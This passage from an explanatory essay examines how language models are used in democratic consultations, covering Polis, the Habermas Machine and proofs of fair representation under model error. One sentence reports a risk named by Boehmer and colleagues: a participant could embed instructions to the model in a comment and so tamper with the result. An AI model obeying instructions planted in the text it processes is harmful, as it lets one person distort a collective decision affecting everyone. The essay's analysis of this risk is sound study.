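# Opacity and reliability of language-model outputs in democratic decision-making: what transparency can and cannot guarantee

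## What is transparent and what is opaque when a procedure calls a language model?

Governments, city councils and researchers now use large language models in democratic procedures to summarise public comments, draft statements that a group might support, or predict what people would think of a proposal they have not seen. A large language model (or "model") is a computer system that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a request. A procedure is the stated sequence of steps that turns people's inputs into a collective output, and one or more of those steps may call a model. Designers can publish such a procedure in full and sometimes prove that it treats groups of participants fairly, but they cannot account in the same way for the text the model produces, some of which is wrong.

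A hypothetical town council wants to close the high street to cars and asks residents what they think. A thousand people write comments. A language model drafts a list of themes, such as "parking" or "deliveries to shops", and assigns each comment to one of them. A published rule ranks the themes by number of comments, and the councillors read the ranked list. The situation is common. *Consultation thematic analysis using large language models*, from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), describes councils with so much text that they often lack the capacity to process it properly by statutory deadlines.

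| Step | Done by | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Residents write comments | People | Whether the comments on file match what people sent |
| Drafting the list of themes | Model | Whether the themes look sensible, but not why the model produced these and no others |
| Assigning comments to themes | Model | Whether a given assignment looks right, but not why the model made it |
| Ranking the themes | Published rule | Everything, by recounting |
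| Reading the ranked list | Councillors | What the councillors say and how they vote |

Suppose 212 comments are assigned to parking and 198 to deliveries. Anyone with the list of assignments can recount and confirm that parking comes first, even if the model has misfiled some comments. If eight of the parking comments, fewer than one in a hundred of all comments, were moved to deliveries, deliveries would lead by 206 to 204. A missing theme can do more damage. If the model never proposes "access for disabled drivers", comments about it may end up under parking, and no recount will reveal them.

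The ranking step is transparent because the council publishes the rule and an outsider can check the result by following it. The model's outputs are opaque because nobody can give a checkable account of why the model produced them. A resident can still look up comment 417, see that the model filed it under parking, and object that it is about wheelchairs. But the resident cannot find out what caused the error, and so cannot tell whether the model made the same error on fifty other comments.

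### Why reading the parameters does not help

Ordinary software would sort the comments by instructions a programmer wrote, such as a list of words that send a comment to "parking". A model contains no such list. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, it is a network of simple units arranged in layers. The strengths of the connections between units are the model's parameters, or weights. During training, an algorithm runs through billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the parameters when the model makes mistakes. Developers choose the examples and the training method, but they do not write the parameters.

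To use the model, the council's software sends it a prompt, which here would contain instructions, the list of themes and a batch of comments. The prompt passes through the layers as numbers, and at the end every piece of text that could come next (a word or part of a word) has a score. The software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one piece, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the piece after that. If $z_i$ is the score of piece $i$, its probability is

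$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, sets how much chance enters. With only two candidates, scoring 2 and 1, the higher one comes up about 73% of the time at $T = 1$ and 88% of the time at $T = 0.5$. As $T$ approaches 0 the higher one wins every time. At ordinary temperatures, then, a comment that sits between two themes can land in one theme on Monday and in the other on Tuesday.

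Whoever runs the model can print out every number in this computation, but nothing labels what the numbers represent. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the strategies a model learns in training are encoded in the billions of computations behind each word and are "inscrutable" to its developers. One reason is that a single unit often responds to several unrelated concepts, as the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains. The leading hypothesis is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. The overlapping features can interfere with each other, which makes it hard to predict the effect of changing one.

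Researchers have begun to study how the parameters of small models work. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the parameters of a four-layer model into simple components and traced how some of these work together, for example when the model closes a bracket or chooses between "his" and "her". They also edited by hand the part of the model that predicts emotions. This is progress, since by their account little had been known about how parameters work. But their model has 67 million parameters, and one with a trillion is about 15,000 times larger. Sorting residents' complaints by theme is also a much less clearly defined task than closing a bracket.

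### Four things that go by the name of transparency

A council that calls its use of a model transparent could mean any of four separate things: that it discloses the use, that it publishes the rule and the prompts, that outsiders can repeat the computation, or that somebody can explain the output.

Disclosure takes one sentence in the consultation report. It tells residents that there is something to ask about, and gives them nothing to check.

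A good real example of published rules and prompts comes from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which has developed a tool that does roughly what the model does in the invented town. DSIT's *Consult* (2025), the public record of the tool, sets out the sequence: classify each response as for or against the proposal, extract themes from batches of responses, merge duplicates, reword the themes neutrally, and map every response to the themes. The department has also released the underlying software, *ThemeFinder*, with the prompts for each stage, so outsiders can read exactly what instructions the model receives.

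The same software works with models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others, and different models can return different themes from identical prompts, so a useful publication has to identify the model precisely. DSIT names GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, but the field for the model's version gives the version of the API the software uses to call the model. Outsiders trying to rerun the analysis would not know which release of GPT-4o to use.

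Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, defines the transparency of democratic decisions as being able to easily replicate the process behind an outcome, and considers this unfeasible for large language models. Even where replication is possible, it shows only that a given input leads to a given output. A resident who reran the sorting ten times and saw comment 417 go to parking each time would know that nobody had tampered with the result, but not why the comment went there.

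An explanation would supply that missing reason in a form that someone can test. In *Consult*, the model returns a reason with each assignment, but it generates this stated reason piece by piece, just as it generates the assignment, so the stated reason also needs explaining. It may still help a reviewer spot a mistake.

The obstacles also differ in kind, and so do their remedies. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell 2016), which discusses systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, distinguishes opacity caused by deliberate corporate or state secrecy, by technical illiteracy, and by the characteristics and scale of machine learning itself. The town council could face all three. If it has withheld its prompts, it can publish them. If no councillor can read the software it publishes, it can hire someone who can. Neither step would make the model's outputs easier to explain, because that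 difficulty is of the third kind.

Commercial models combine these obstacles. OpenAI does not publish the parameters of GPT-4o, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop, safeguard and evaluate most of the advanced models. Some governments and researchers therefore want models under public control. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a doctoral thesis on political uses of these systems, cites the Apertus and Mimir initiatives as examples. Public control can greatly reduce secrecy, but it does not make individual outputs easier to explain.

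### Reliable and opaque, transparent and unreliable

Transparency and accuracy are separate properties of a step, though people often confuse them. In *Consult*, the step that judges whether a response answers the question at all is opaque but fairly reliable. DSIT had two policy advisors label 200 responses to each of three consultation questions, and treated the labels of a senior advisor as correct. GPT-4o agreed with the senior advisor about 95% of the time on this judgement, comparable with the human labellers. Nobody could explain how it reached any one of those judgements, but DSIT could still measure their accuracy by comparing the outputs with the senior advisor's labels.

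Opacity doesn't prove reliability either. The same model did less well on a harder task, matching the senior advisor's themes 62% of the time, compared with 70–73% for the two humans. DSIT points out that this measure gives no credit for partial matches when a response has several themes. The two humans also agreed with each other only 62% of the time, so the "correct" theme is partly a matter of opinion. For the town council, this means that a good score on one query (one defined question that a procedure puts to the model) is weak evidence of how well the model will do on the next, even with the same model and the same comments.

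A step can be transparent but unreliable even when it doesn't involve a language model. Polis is an online platform where participants submit short statements and vote on each other's. Most people vote on only some of the statements, and the method Polis uses to draw its map of opinion cannot handle gaps, so Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. If 60 of the 100 people who voted on a statement approved it, and approval counts as 1 and disapproval as 0, then everyone who did not vote on it gets 0.6. Any outsider can verify the arithmetic, but 0.6 is a poor guess about a particular person, since a participant who would have objected strongly gets the same value as one who would have approved strongly. Grossi notes that one may consider the method crude, and adds the democratic objection that it attributes attitudes to people who never expressed them.

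Grossi could make that criticism because the method is public. A transparent step can be just as wrong as an opaque one, but its main advantage seems to be that outsiders can find the fault, say exactly where it lies and propose a replacement. Grossi also suggests that designers should perhaps prefer a checkable algorithm that does a job approximately to a language model that does it better, except where the legitimacy of the decision matters less, as with frequent, low-stakes decisions. Counting keywords would be checkable, but it would file "I don't care about parking" under parking. Whether to accept such errors depends on how much legitimacy matters, and a council with a thousand comments and a deadline may judge that differently from Grossi.

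### A transparent process with opaque outputs

*Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) states the distinction concisely, and its procedure is much more rigorous than the town council's. The procedure turns people's written opinions into a slate, a short list of statements meant to represent everyone in proportion to their numbers. It sends the model two kinds of query. A generative query asks for a new statement that as many people as possible in a group would support. A discriminative query asks how strongly a given person would agree with a given statement.

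The procedure combines these queries with a rule that anyone can follow. The slate has a budget of $B$ words for $n$ participants, and a statement of $c$ words gets in only if at least $cn/B$ participants, rounded up, support it. One of the paper's tests used comments from 41 participants in a consultation on improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky, with a budget of 164 words, or four words per person. A 40-word statement therefore needed $40 \times 41 / 164 = 10$ supporters. An outsider can check that the procedure counted ten supporters, but those ten people never saw the statement. The model predicted their support from what they had written earlier.

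According to the impact statement at the end of the paper, the algorithmic process is transparent, while "LLM-generated outputs are inherently opaque and may lack reliability". The first claim holds up well, because the rule is in the paper and the code is public. "Inherently" is a little strong, since researchers can now trace some behaviour in small models, but it is fair for the models that anyone would use for this job. The doubt about reliability rests partly on the paper's own finding that GPT-4o's answers could depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. Two versions of the discriminative query produced ratings with a relatively low correlation, so at least one set must often have been wrong. The paper's theorems allow for such errors, with a fairness guarantee that weakens as the errors grow, but a council cannot use them to work out how large the errors are in its own consultation.

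Boehmer and colleagues list two further risks. The model may favor certain viewpoints, either by misjudging what people would support or by writing too many statements of one kind and too few of another. Residents' comments also go straight into the prompt, so a participant could tamper with the result by writing a comment that contains instructions to the model. Boehmer and colleagues consider all of these risks particularly acute in politics, and say their work is "at most intended to inform decision making and not to automate" it. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* similarly argues that such systems should work mainly as decision support.

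The limit reflects what the authors intend and does not follow from their mathematics. The algorithm would run the same way whether a council discussed the slate for a month or adopted it the same evening.

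## Where does the model sit in existing democratic procedures?

Researchers have documented two systems in enough detail to go through step by step. Polis, a platform where participants vote on each other's statements, needs no language model in its original form. The software uses only the table of votes, never the text of the statements, according to *Algorithms*, the documentation from the Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis. The Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind, uses one model to write statements for a group and another to predict how each member would rank them.

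### How Polis turns votes into a map

An organiser opens a Polis conversation with a few statements. Participants respond to one statement at a time by agreeing, disagreeing or passing, and can add their own statements. Taiwan used the platform to discuss the regulation of Uber and Airbnb. The software keeps a table with one row per participant and one column per statement, scoring agreement as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0 (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021, *Polis*).

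Suppose the town council had put its question about cars to Polis, and five residents had voted on three statements:

| Resident | "Close the street to cars" | "Vans need access all day" | "Add more benches" | Position on the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +1 | −1 | +1 | (1.45, −0.23) |
| Ben | +1 | −1 | +1 | (1.45, −0.23) |
| Cal | −1 | +1 | +1 | (−1.12, 0.96) |
| Dee | −1 | +1 | −1 | (−1.96, −0.86) |
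| Eve | no vote, filled with 0 | no vote, filled with 0 | +1 | (0.17, 0.36) |

Eve voted only on benches, so Polis fills in her missing votes on the other two statements with the average vote on each. Both averages are 0, because two residents agreed and two disagreed with each statement.

**Drawing the map.** Three votes per person make each resident a point in three-dimensional space, and a hundred statements would need a hundred dimensions. Principal component analysis finds the flat surface that lies closest to all the points. If $x_i$ is the row of resident $i$ and $\hat{x}_i$ the nearest point to it on the surface, the method chooses the surface that minimises

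$$\sum_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2$$

Here the surface fits perfectly, because everyone voted in opposite ways on the first two statements. The first map coordinate, which mostly measures the dispute about cars, is 0.64 × (vote on closing the street) − 0.64 × (vote on vans) + 0.42 × (vote on benches − 0.6), where 0.6 is the average vote on benches.

The real software drops anyone with fewer than seven votes, so Eve would not appear. It also moves people who skipped many statements further from the centre, because filling in their missing votes with averages pulls them towards it.

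Polis finds groups of participants using k-means clustering, which starts with a guess at the centre of each group. It puts every participant in the group with the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until nobody changes group. The aim is to minimise the total squared distance between participants and their group's centre. Polis tries every number of groups from two to five and keeps the number that separates participants most clearly.

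With two groups, Ana and Ben end up together, and so do Cal and Dee. The total is 3.33 if Eve joins Ana and Ben, and 4.00 if she joins Cal and Dee. Because Eve likes benches, the better solution places her with the people who want to close the street, even though she has never voted on cars.

To find consensus, Polis estimates the chance that a member of each group agrees with a statement, as (1 + agreements) / (2 + votes cast), and multiplies the results across groups. With Eve in the first group, benches score 4/5 × 2/4 = 0.40 and closing the street scores 3/4 × 1/4 = 0.19. A statement needs support in every group to score well, so a large group cannot push its favourite to the top alone. The scores count only votes that people cast, but the groups depend on the filled-in votes.

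### A published method can still be questionable

Every step above follows a published rule, but Eve's case still supports Grossi's objection to attributed attitudes. If she had voted and opposed closing the street, her row would have been identical to Cal's.

Grossi also objects to the choice of standard methods. Principal component analysis was not designed for agree-or-disagree data, and it minimises the total error without guaranteeing that the map represents any particular group well. If forty people in a thousand care about wheelchair access, they contribute little to the total, so the map can hide their disagreement with everyone else while barely increasing the error. K-means has a similar weakness, since it can put some people in a group whose centre is far from their own views. Researchers have developed clustering methods with explicit fairness goals, and Grossi argues that the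 platforms need an equivalent for drawing the map.

There is some evidence that participants notice the difference. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which a nationally representative sample felt better represented by a summary from a social-choice algorithm (one designed as a fair voting rule) than by Polis's summary.

In his own study of 119 Polis conversations, Gelauff raises a more basic problem, which is that outsiders cannot reproduce the groups. In the example, k-means can stop in two different places depending on where it started, because once Eve is in a group, she pulls its centre far enough towards her to stay there. Polis starts each update from the result of the previous one, so the order in which votes arrived can affect the final groups. Organisers publish the votes but not those intermediate results. When Gelauff applied the software's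 rule to the final votes alone, the number of groups matched the reported number in only 70 of 112 conversations. He points out that the recomputed numbers are not necessarily better. But an outsider with the code and all the votes still cannot check the result, so publishing a rule does not always make a step transparent.

People also make choices that no published rule settles. In 112 of the conversations, organisers rejected about 45% of participants' statements, and Polis does not notify the people who wrote them. Polis also counts participants as agreeing with their own statements without asking them. Gelauff could estimate the writer's view for about half of these statements, and in 18.5% of those cases the writer's other votes suggested that they disagreed with the statement. Some people presumably submit a view they oppose to see how others vote on it.

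The order in which people see statements is also meant to favour those that many people agree with. After ten votes, a statement with ten agreements should be 121 times as likely to come up next as one with ten disagreements, other things being equal. From March 2025 to July 2026, a bug switched this weighting off, and every statement had the same chance. Gelauff could establish this because the code is public. But publishing code does not ensure that anyone will check it, and this code was also public during the sixteen months in which the bug persisted.

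### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested their system on 5,734 people in the UK. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. A group of usually five people discussed a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, without ever talking to each other. The procedure ran as follows:

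1. Each participant wrote a short opinion in private, 65 words on average.
2. A model drafted candidate group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicted how each participant would rank the candidates.
4. A published voting rule, the Schulze method, counted the predicted rankings and picked a winner.
5. Participants ranked several such winners themselves, and the same rule picked one.
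6. Participants wrote critiques of that statement, the system produced revised statements from them, and participants ranked again.
7. Participants chose between the best first statement and the best revised one.

The researchers made both models by further training Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, on data from earlier participants. Under the Schulze method, a statement wins if it beats each of the others in a pairwise comparison. The method also has a fixed rule for resolving cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

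The counting in step 4 is therefore transparent, but it counts predicted rankings rather than ballots. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026), the system draws 16 drafts and keeps the predicted winner, and it does this four times to produce the four statements that participants rank. It discards the other 60 drafts before anyone in the group has read them. If the second model predicts that a group of five prefers draft X to draft Y by three to two, but is wrong about one of the three, then the group actually prefers Y and can't object to the choice because no one in it knows that Y existed.

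The real vote in step 5 limits the damage, since participants can reject a bad statement in favour of a better one. They can also object in their critiques. But they can choose only among the four remaining drafts, and their critiques go back to the same two models.

In a later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) call steps 2 to 4 a simulated election. They compare a model that predicts some people's preferences less accurately to a ballot paper that some voters find confusing, and mention people who write in non-standard English as a group at risk. One remedy they propose is to show participants the predictions so that they can correct them. This seems worth doing, because when the researchers removed parts of the system one at a time, they found that the simulated election, which relies on predictions participants don't see, contributed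 most to the statements' popularity.

### What the experiments found

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by recruiting 75 groups of six and making one member of each group the mediator. These mediators were trained for the task but were not professionals, and they earned a generous bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%, a modest lead for the machine. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether they summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

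The critiques helped. In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 participants, people preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. People might prefer a revision just because it comes later and they have put work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some second-round statements came from a version of the system that had not seen the critiques. The statements that took account of the critiques still did better.

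Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of an issue, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, but did not change in 75 groups that only read and rated each other's opinions. This suggests that mediation matters, but not that the mediator has to be a model. In an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly in rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

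The paper reports that the first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, equal to the minority's average share of the group, and that the revised statements gave them 0.36. The researchers measured these weights by using another trained system to convert each text into a list of numbers, then placing the text on a line from "agree" to "disagree". Positions on that line correlated with people's stated views at 0.64, which is good enough for comparing hundreds of groups but leaves a lot of room for error in any single one.

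Finally, the researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people representative of the UK population, in three weekly sessions on nine questions. Agreement within groups rose again. On some questions, opinion also moved in the same direction across groups. The share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, for example, while views on Brexit did not move. This virtual assembly left out the expert testimony and fact-finding of a real citizens' assembly. The machine does not check facts either, so a group that starts with a false belief could well agree on a statement that contains it.

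### The criticism since 2024

Some of the criticism is about the voting rule. Chooi and colleagues argue that the Schulze method is a poor tool for finding common ground because it lets a slim majority override everyone else, and that the minority weights above hold only on average. If the model writes 99 neutral statements that people see as interchangeable and one that insults a minority, the insulting statement wins if a slight majority likes it best.

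They propose a rule that guarantees coalitions a veto. A coalition with a share $s$ of the participants can block a statement if all its members prefer the same alternatives to it and those make up more than a share $1 - s$ of the alternatives. In a group of five with 16 drafts, any two people could block a draft if both ranked the same ten others above it. In tests, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that fell well short of this standard. The voters in those tests were characters played by ChatGPT, so the tests do not show how often real groups would run into the problem. The argument about the rule doesn't depend on the tests, and the problem is easy to fix by replacing one published rule with another.

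Others object to the goal. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine overvalues agreement, confines people to private writing and ranking, and lets a model set the agenda, since a model generated the questions. The last point applies more to the experiment than to the system, because a council would bring its own question. The first two are harder to answer, since private participation and the search for endorsement are central to the design. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, also doubts the kind of agreement that a consensus generator produces. According to the summary of Volpe's argument in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Habermas never held that deliberation should aim at consensus. Habermas publicly distanced himself from the project in April 2025, according to the blog post *Habermas distances himself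 from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025).

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that a group statement can set out a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of the discussion without sharing every view in it. That is a reasonable defence of the statements, but it makes a high endorsement rate harder to interpret, because people who endorse a summary as fair may still disagree about what to do.

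A third worry is that people may trust the system for the wrong reasons. Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg, in a letter to *Science* that MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises, suggest that trust in the system may come from misunderstanding its design choices, such as the ranking method. If people take the statements to be objective, they could be supporting them partly because an algorithm wrote them.

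### Two ways to fill in missing opinions

| Task | Polis | Habermas Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Writing statements | Participants and organisers | Model |
| Removing statements before people vote | Organisers, using their own judgement | Published rule, applied to a model's predictions |
| Supplying opinions that people have not given | Published rule: the average vote | Model: a predicted ranking |
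| Combining opinions | Published rule, though outsiders cannot reproduce the groups | Published rule |
| Participants' own votes | On as many statements as they like | On the few statements that survive |

Polis and the Habermas Machine both fill in opinions that nobody has expressed. Polis uses averages, which are crude, but anyone can see where they are. The Habermas Machine uses what each person wrote, which should produce better guesses, but nobody can check why it made them. Because neither system asks the person, Grossi's objection to attributed attitudes applies to both. A more accurate model would weaken the objection but not remove it.

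The difference matters more in larger groups. Five people can read a statement and notice that it leaves out what they said. Tessler, Evans and colleagues note that with a thousand participants, it becomes hard even to tell whether a statement rests on opinions the model made up. They suggest having 100 groups of ten each agree on a statement, then ten clusters of ten groups, then all the clusters together. Each person could check their own group's statement, but an error in the two later rounds would be harder to catch.

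### What a model can do, and what its errors change

Designers can also give a model a smaller role. Grossi, who is cautious about language models in general, thinks they could be extremely useful for translating between participants. They can help moderate discussions too. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which a model suggested less hostile wording to Americans arguing about gun control. People accepted about two thirds of the suggestions, and the conversations improved. Because participants could reject any suggestion, an unsuitable one did little harm.

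Government consultation tools mostly group and summarise comments. Generative social choice, like the Habermas Machine, uses models both to write and to predict, and a digital twin (a model set up to predict one person's political preferences) takes prediction furthest. Predictions can also be wrong about a whole group. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave model agents the initial answers of real people to a logic puzzle and let them discuss it. The simulated groups reached full consensus more often than the human ones, by at least 34 percentage points. This result may not carry over to political questions, but a council that relied on such a simulation could conclude that its residents agree when they don't.

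| Role of the model | What an error changes | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Translate | People vote on a claim the author did not make | Someone who reads both languages |
| Moderate | A legitimate view never comes to a vote, or abuse gets through | The author of a rejected statement, if someone tells them |
| Group | The count for each theme, and so which theme comes first | Anyone who rereads the comment |
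| Summarise | What decision-makers believe people said | Participants who look for their own point |
| Write | Which options people can choose from | Participants can reject a bad statement, but may not think of a missing one |
| Predict votes | Which statements survive, or which one wins | The person whose vote the model predicted, if they can see the prediction |

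## What can be proved about a procedure whose model makes errors?

Researchers can prove that a procedure is fair without knowing how its model works, provided they assume something about the model's answers. The slate procedure that Boehmer and colleagues published in 2025 builds on *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2024). That earlier paper proves that its procedure represents people fairly if the model answers every query perfectly, and then tests how well a real model answers the queries.

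One advantage of this split is that the proofs will still hold as models improve and their answers come closer to perfect. But a council has to use a model that exists now, so the 2025 paper extends the proof to models that make errors.

### The queries and the fairness condition

Any possible statement is a candidate for the slate, so the procedure cannot go through the candidates one by one. Instead, it uses discriminative and generative queries. The perfect answer to a discriminative query about person $i$ and statement $\alpha$ is $u_i(\alpha)$, the rating that the person would actually give. A generative query, in the version of Fish and colleagues, specifies a group and a number $r$. The perfect answer is the statement whose $r$-th highest rating in the group is as high as possible. For a group of 20 with $r = 20$, this is the statement whose lowest rating is as high as possible. With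 $r = 1$, it is the statement with the highest rating from any one person, even if the other 19 dislike it.

Perfection is a much stronger requirement for a generative query than for a predicted rating. A resident could confirm or correct a predicted rating, but nobody can compare a statement with all the others the model might have written.

The fairness condition is balanced justified representation (BJR). Suppose a slate has $k$ statements for $n$ people. Match each person to one statement, so that each statement represents $n/k$ people, rounded up or down, and write $\omega(i)$ for the statement matched to person $i$. A group $S$ has a justified complaint if there is some statement $\alpha$, on the slate or not, and some rating $\theta$ for which all of the following hold:

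- $|S| \ge n/k$, so the group is large enough to deserve a statement.
- $u_i(\alpha) \ge \theta$ for every member, so the group agrees on one.
- $u_i(\omega(i)) < \theta$ for every member, so the slate has ignored them all.

The slate satisfies BJR if some balanced matching leaves no group with a justified complaint.

A single satisfied member is enough to defeat a group's complaint, but the guarantee is stronger for larger groups. With a thousand people and five statements, a group needs 200 members to complain. If 300 people agree on a statement, at least 101 of them must be satisfied, because any 200 dissatisfied members would have a complaint of their own.

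Fish and colleagues show that there isn't always a slate that meets a stricter condition, under which a group can complain whenever every member prefers the same other statement to their own, even without a common rating $\theta$. In their example, six people have cyclic preferences, and whichever three statements are on the slate, some pair would rather share a different one.

The balanced matching prevents a different kind of unfairness, in which a slate misrepresents how many people hold each view. Suppose 90 out of 100 residents want to close the high street and ten want to keep it open. A slate with one statement of equal length for each side gives everyone a statement they like, but a councillor reading it could easily think the town was evenly split. Boehmer and colleagues use an example like this to explain why a statement should represent only as many people as its share of the slate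 allows.

### The greedy procedure on six residents

Suppose the council wants three statements to represent Ana, Ben, Cal, Dee and Eve from the Polis example and a sixth resident, Fay. Each statement represents two people. The table shows how the six residents would rate three possible statements from 1 to 6 if asked.

| Resident | "Close the street to cars" | "Keep the street open for deliveries" | "Close the street at weekends only" |
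|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Ben | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Cal | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Dee | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Eve | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Fay | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The procedure of Fish and colleagues is greedy, meaning that it takes the best available statement in each round and never goes back:

1. It sends a generative query for all six residents with $r = 2$. The second-highest ratings of the three statements are 6, 5 and 4, so the answer is "Close the street to cars". Discriminative queries identify Ana and Ben as the two who like it most. The statement goes on the slate, and Ana and Ben leave the pool.
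2. Among the other four, the second-highest ratings are 2, 5 and 4. "Keep the street open for deliveries" goes on the slate, and Cal and Dee leave.
3. Only Eve and Fay remain. The lower of their two ratings is highest for "Close the street at weekends only", at 4.

Nobody has a justified complaint here, and the same is true whenever the queries are answered perfectly. If a group is large enough to deserve a statement, and its members would all rate some statement $\alpha$ at $\theta$ or higher, then the whole group is still in the pool at the start of the round in which its first member leaves. In that round, $\alpha$ is therefore a possible answer to the generative query, with enough ratings of at least $\theta$. A perfect answer is at least as good as $\alpha$, so everyone who leaves in that round rates their own statement at $\theta$ or higher. This includes a member of the group, so the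 group has no justified complaint.

Suppose the model never generates "Keep the street open for deliveries". The first round goes as before. In the second round, the best remaining statement is the one about weekends, so the procedure assigns it to Eve and Fay and removes them. The best statement the model generates for Cal and Dee is also the one about weekends, which they rate 3 and 2 (a slate may contain the same statement twice). Cal and Dee are a group of two who would both rate the missing statement at least 5, and both were assigned a statement they rate well below that. The slate therefore violates BJR, even though the software followed every rule.

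A generative query about a whole town needs a prompt containing every resident's opinions, but a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Making more queries about smaller groups does not solve this in general. By a theorem in the paper, if there are 1,000 residents and four statements, and each prompt covers at most 125 residents, no procedure can guarantee BJR with fewer than about 558 million generative queries.

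Fish and colleagues point out that the cases behind that number are artificial. Opinions in them have so little structure that a great many small groups each have a statement that only they like. If opinions instead vary along a few dimensions, such as religious to secular, the procedure can query a random sample of residents and still satisfy BJR with high probability. The sample size does not grow with the population, but it does grow with the fourth power of the number of statements. For five statements, that power is 625, which must be multiplied by further factors, so the result is probably more useful to a country than to a town of a thousand people.

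### Four kinds of error

Boehmer and colleagues no longer assume perfect answers. They also replace the fixed number of statements with the word budget described earlier, so a statement of $c$ words needs $cn/B$ supporters, rounded up. Their generative query takes a group, a rating level $\ell$ and a maximum length $x$. The perfect answer is the statement of at most $x$ words that the largest number of group members would rate at $\ell$ or higher.

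They then allow the answers to be wrong in four ways:

| Error | What it measures | Perfect value | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | How many levels a predicted rating can be from the real one | 0 | With β = 1, a real rating of 4 can come back as 3, 4 or 5 |
| γ | The share of the possible supporters that the model's statement wins | 1 | With γ = 0.8, the model can return a statement with 40 supporters where 50 were possible |
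| δ | How many levels of agreement the model loses in writing the statement | 0 | With δ = 1, a query for a statement that people would rate 5 can return one that they rate 4 |
| μ | The share of the permitted length within which the model finds the best statements | 1 | With μ = 0.8 and a limit of 50 words, the model only has to match the best statements of up to 40 words |

Boehmer and colleagues included the error μ because GPT-4o often wrote fewer words than the limit allowed, as if the limit were lower.

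The three errors in generation combine into one condition. Write $\text{sup}(\alpha, S, \ell)$ for the number of people in group $S$ who would rate $\alpha$ at $\ell$ or higher. The model's statement $\alpha^*$ must then satisfy

$$\text{sup}(\alpha^*, S, \ell - \delta) \;\ge\; \gamma \cdot \max_{c(\alpha) \le \lceil \mu x \rceil} \text{sup}(\alpha, S, \ell)$$

where $c(\alpha)$ is the length of $\alpha$ in words.

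The procedure works down from the highest level of agreement:

1. Start at the top rating, with everyone in the pool.
2. For each possible length, request statements that as many people as possible would rate at the current level, and at every level above it.
3. Predict how each person in the pool would rate each of these statements, and count those at or above the current level as supporters.
4. If the statement with the most supporters has enough of them for its length, put it on the slate. Remove as many people as its length requires, starting with those who have the highest predicted ratings.
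5. When no length produces another statement, lower the level by one and go back to step 2.

The software runs the same way whatever the errors are, so nobody needs to know them in advance. They matter only for what the theorem guarantees about the result.

### What the theorem guarantees

With errors, BJR has to give way a little. Boehmer and colleagues relax it with two numbers, $b$ and $d$. A group now has a justified complaint about a missing statement $\alpha$ only if

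$$|S| \ge d \left\lceil \frac{c(\alpha)\, n}{B} \right\rceil, \qquad u_i(\alpha) \ge \theta \qquad \text{and} \qquad u_i(\omega(i)) < \theta - b$$

where the last two conditions apply to every member. So $d$ is how many times larger the group must be, and $b$ is how far short of $\theta$ its members' own statements can fall before they count as ignored. With $b = 0$ and $d = 1$ this is BJR with word lengths. Their main theorem, Theorem 3.2, guarantees that no group has a justified complaint when

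$$b = 2\beta + \delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad d = \frac{1}{\gamma\mu}$$

Suppose 100 residents share a slate of 100 words. If the model is perfect, a group needs ten members to claim a ten-word statement. Now suppose the model's predictions are off by at most one level (β = 1) and it finds at least 80% of the possible supporters (γ = 0.8), with no other errors (δ = 0, μ = 1). Then $d = 1/0.8 = 1.25$, so the group needs 12.5 members, rounded up to 13. Since $b = 2$, the group can object only if every member's own statement falls more than two levels short of $\theta$. If all 13 would rate the missing statement 6, they can object only if each rates their own statement 3 or lower.

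Small groups lose more from this than large ones. With a perfect model, eight wheelchair users among the 100 residents could claim an eight-word statement. With γ = 0.8, the theorem guarantees them only six words, because seven would require nine people. A group of 40 loses a fifth of its claim, but it can still make its point in the remaining 32 words.

The number $b$ does more damage on a short rating scale:

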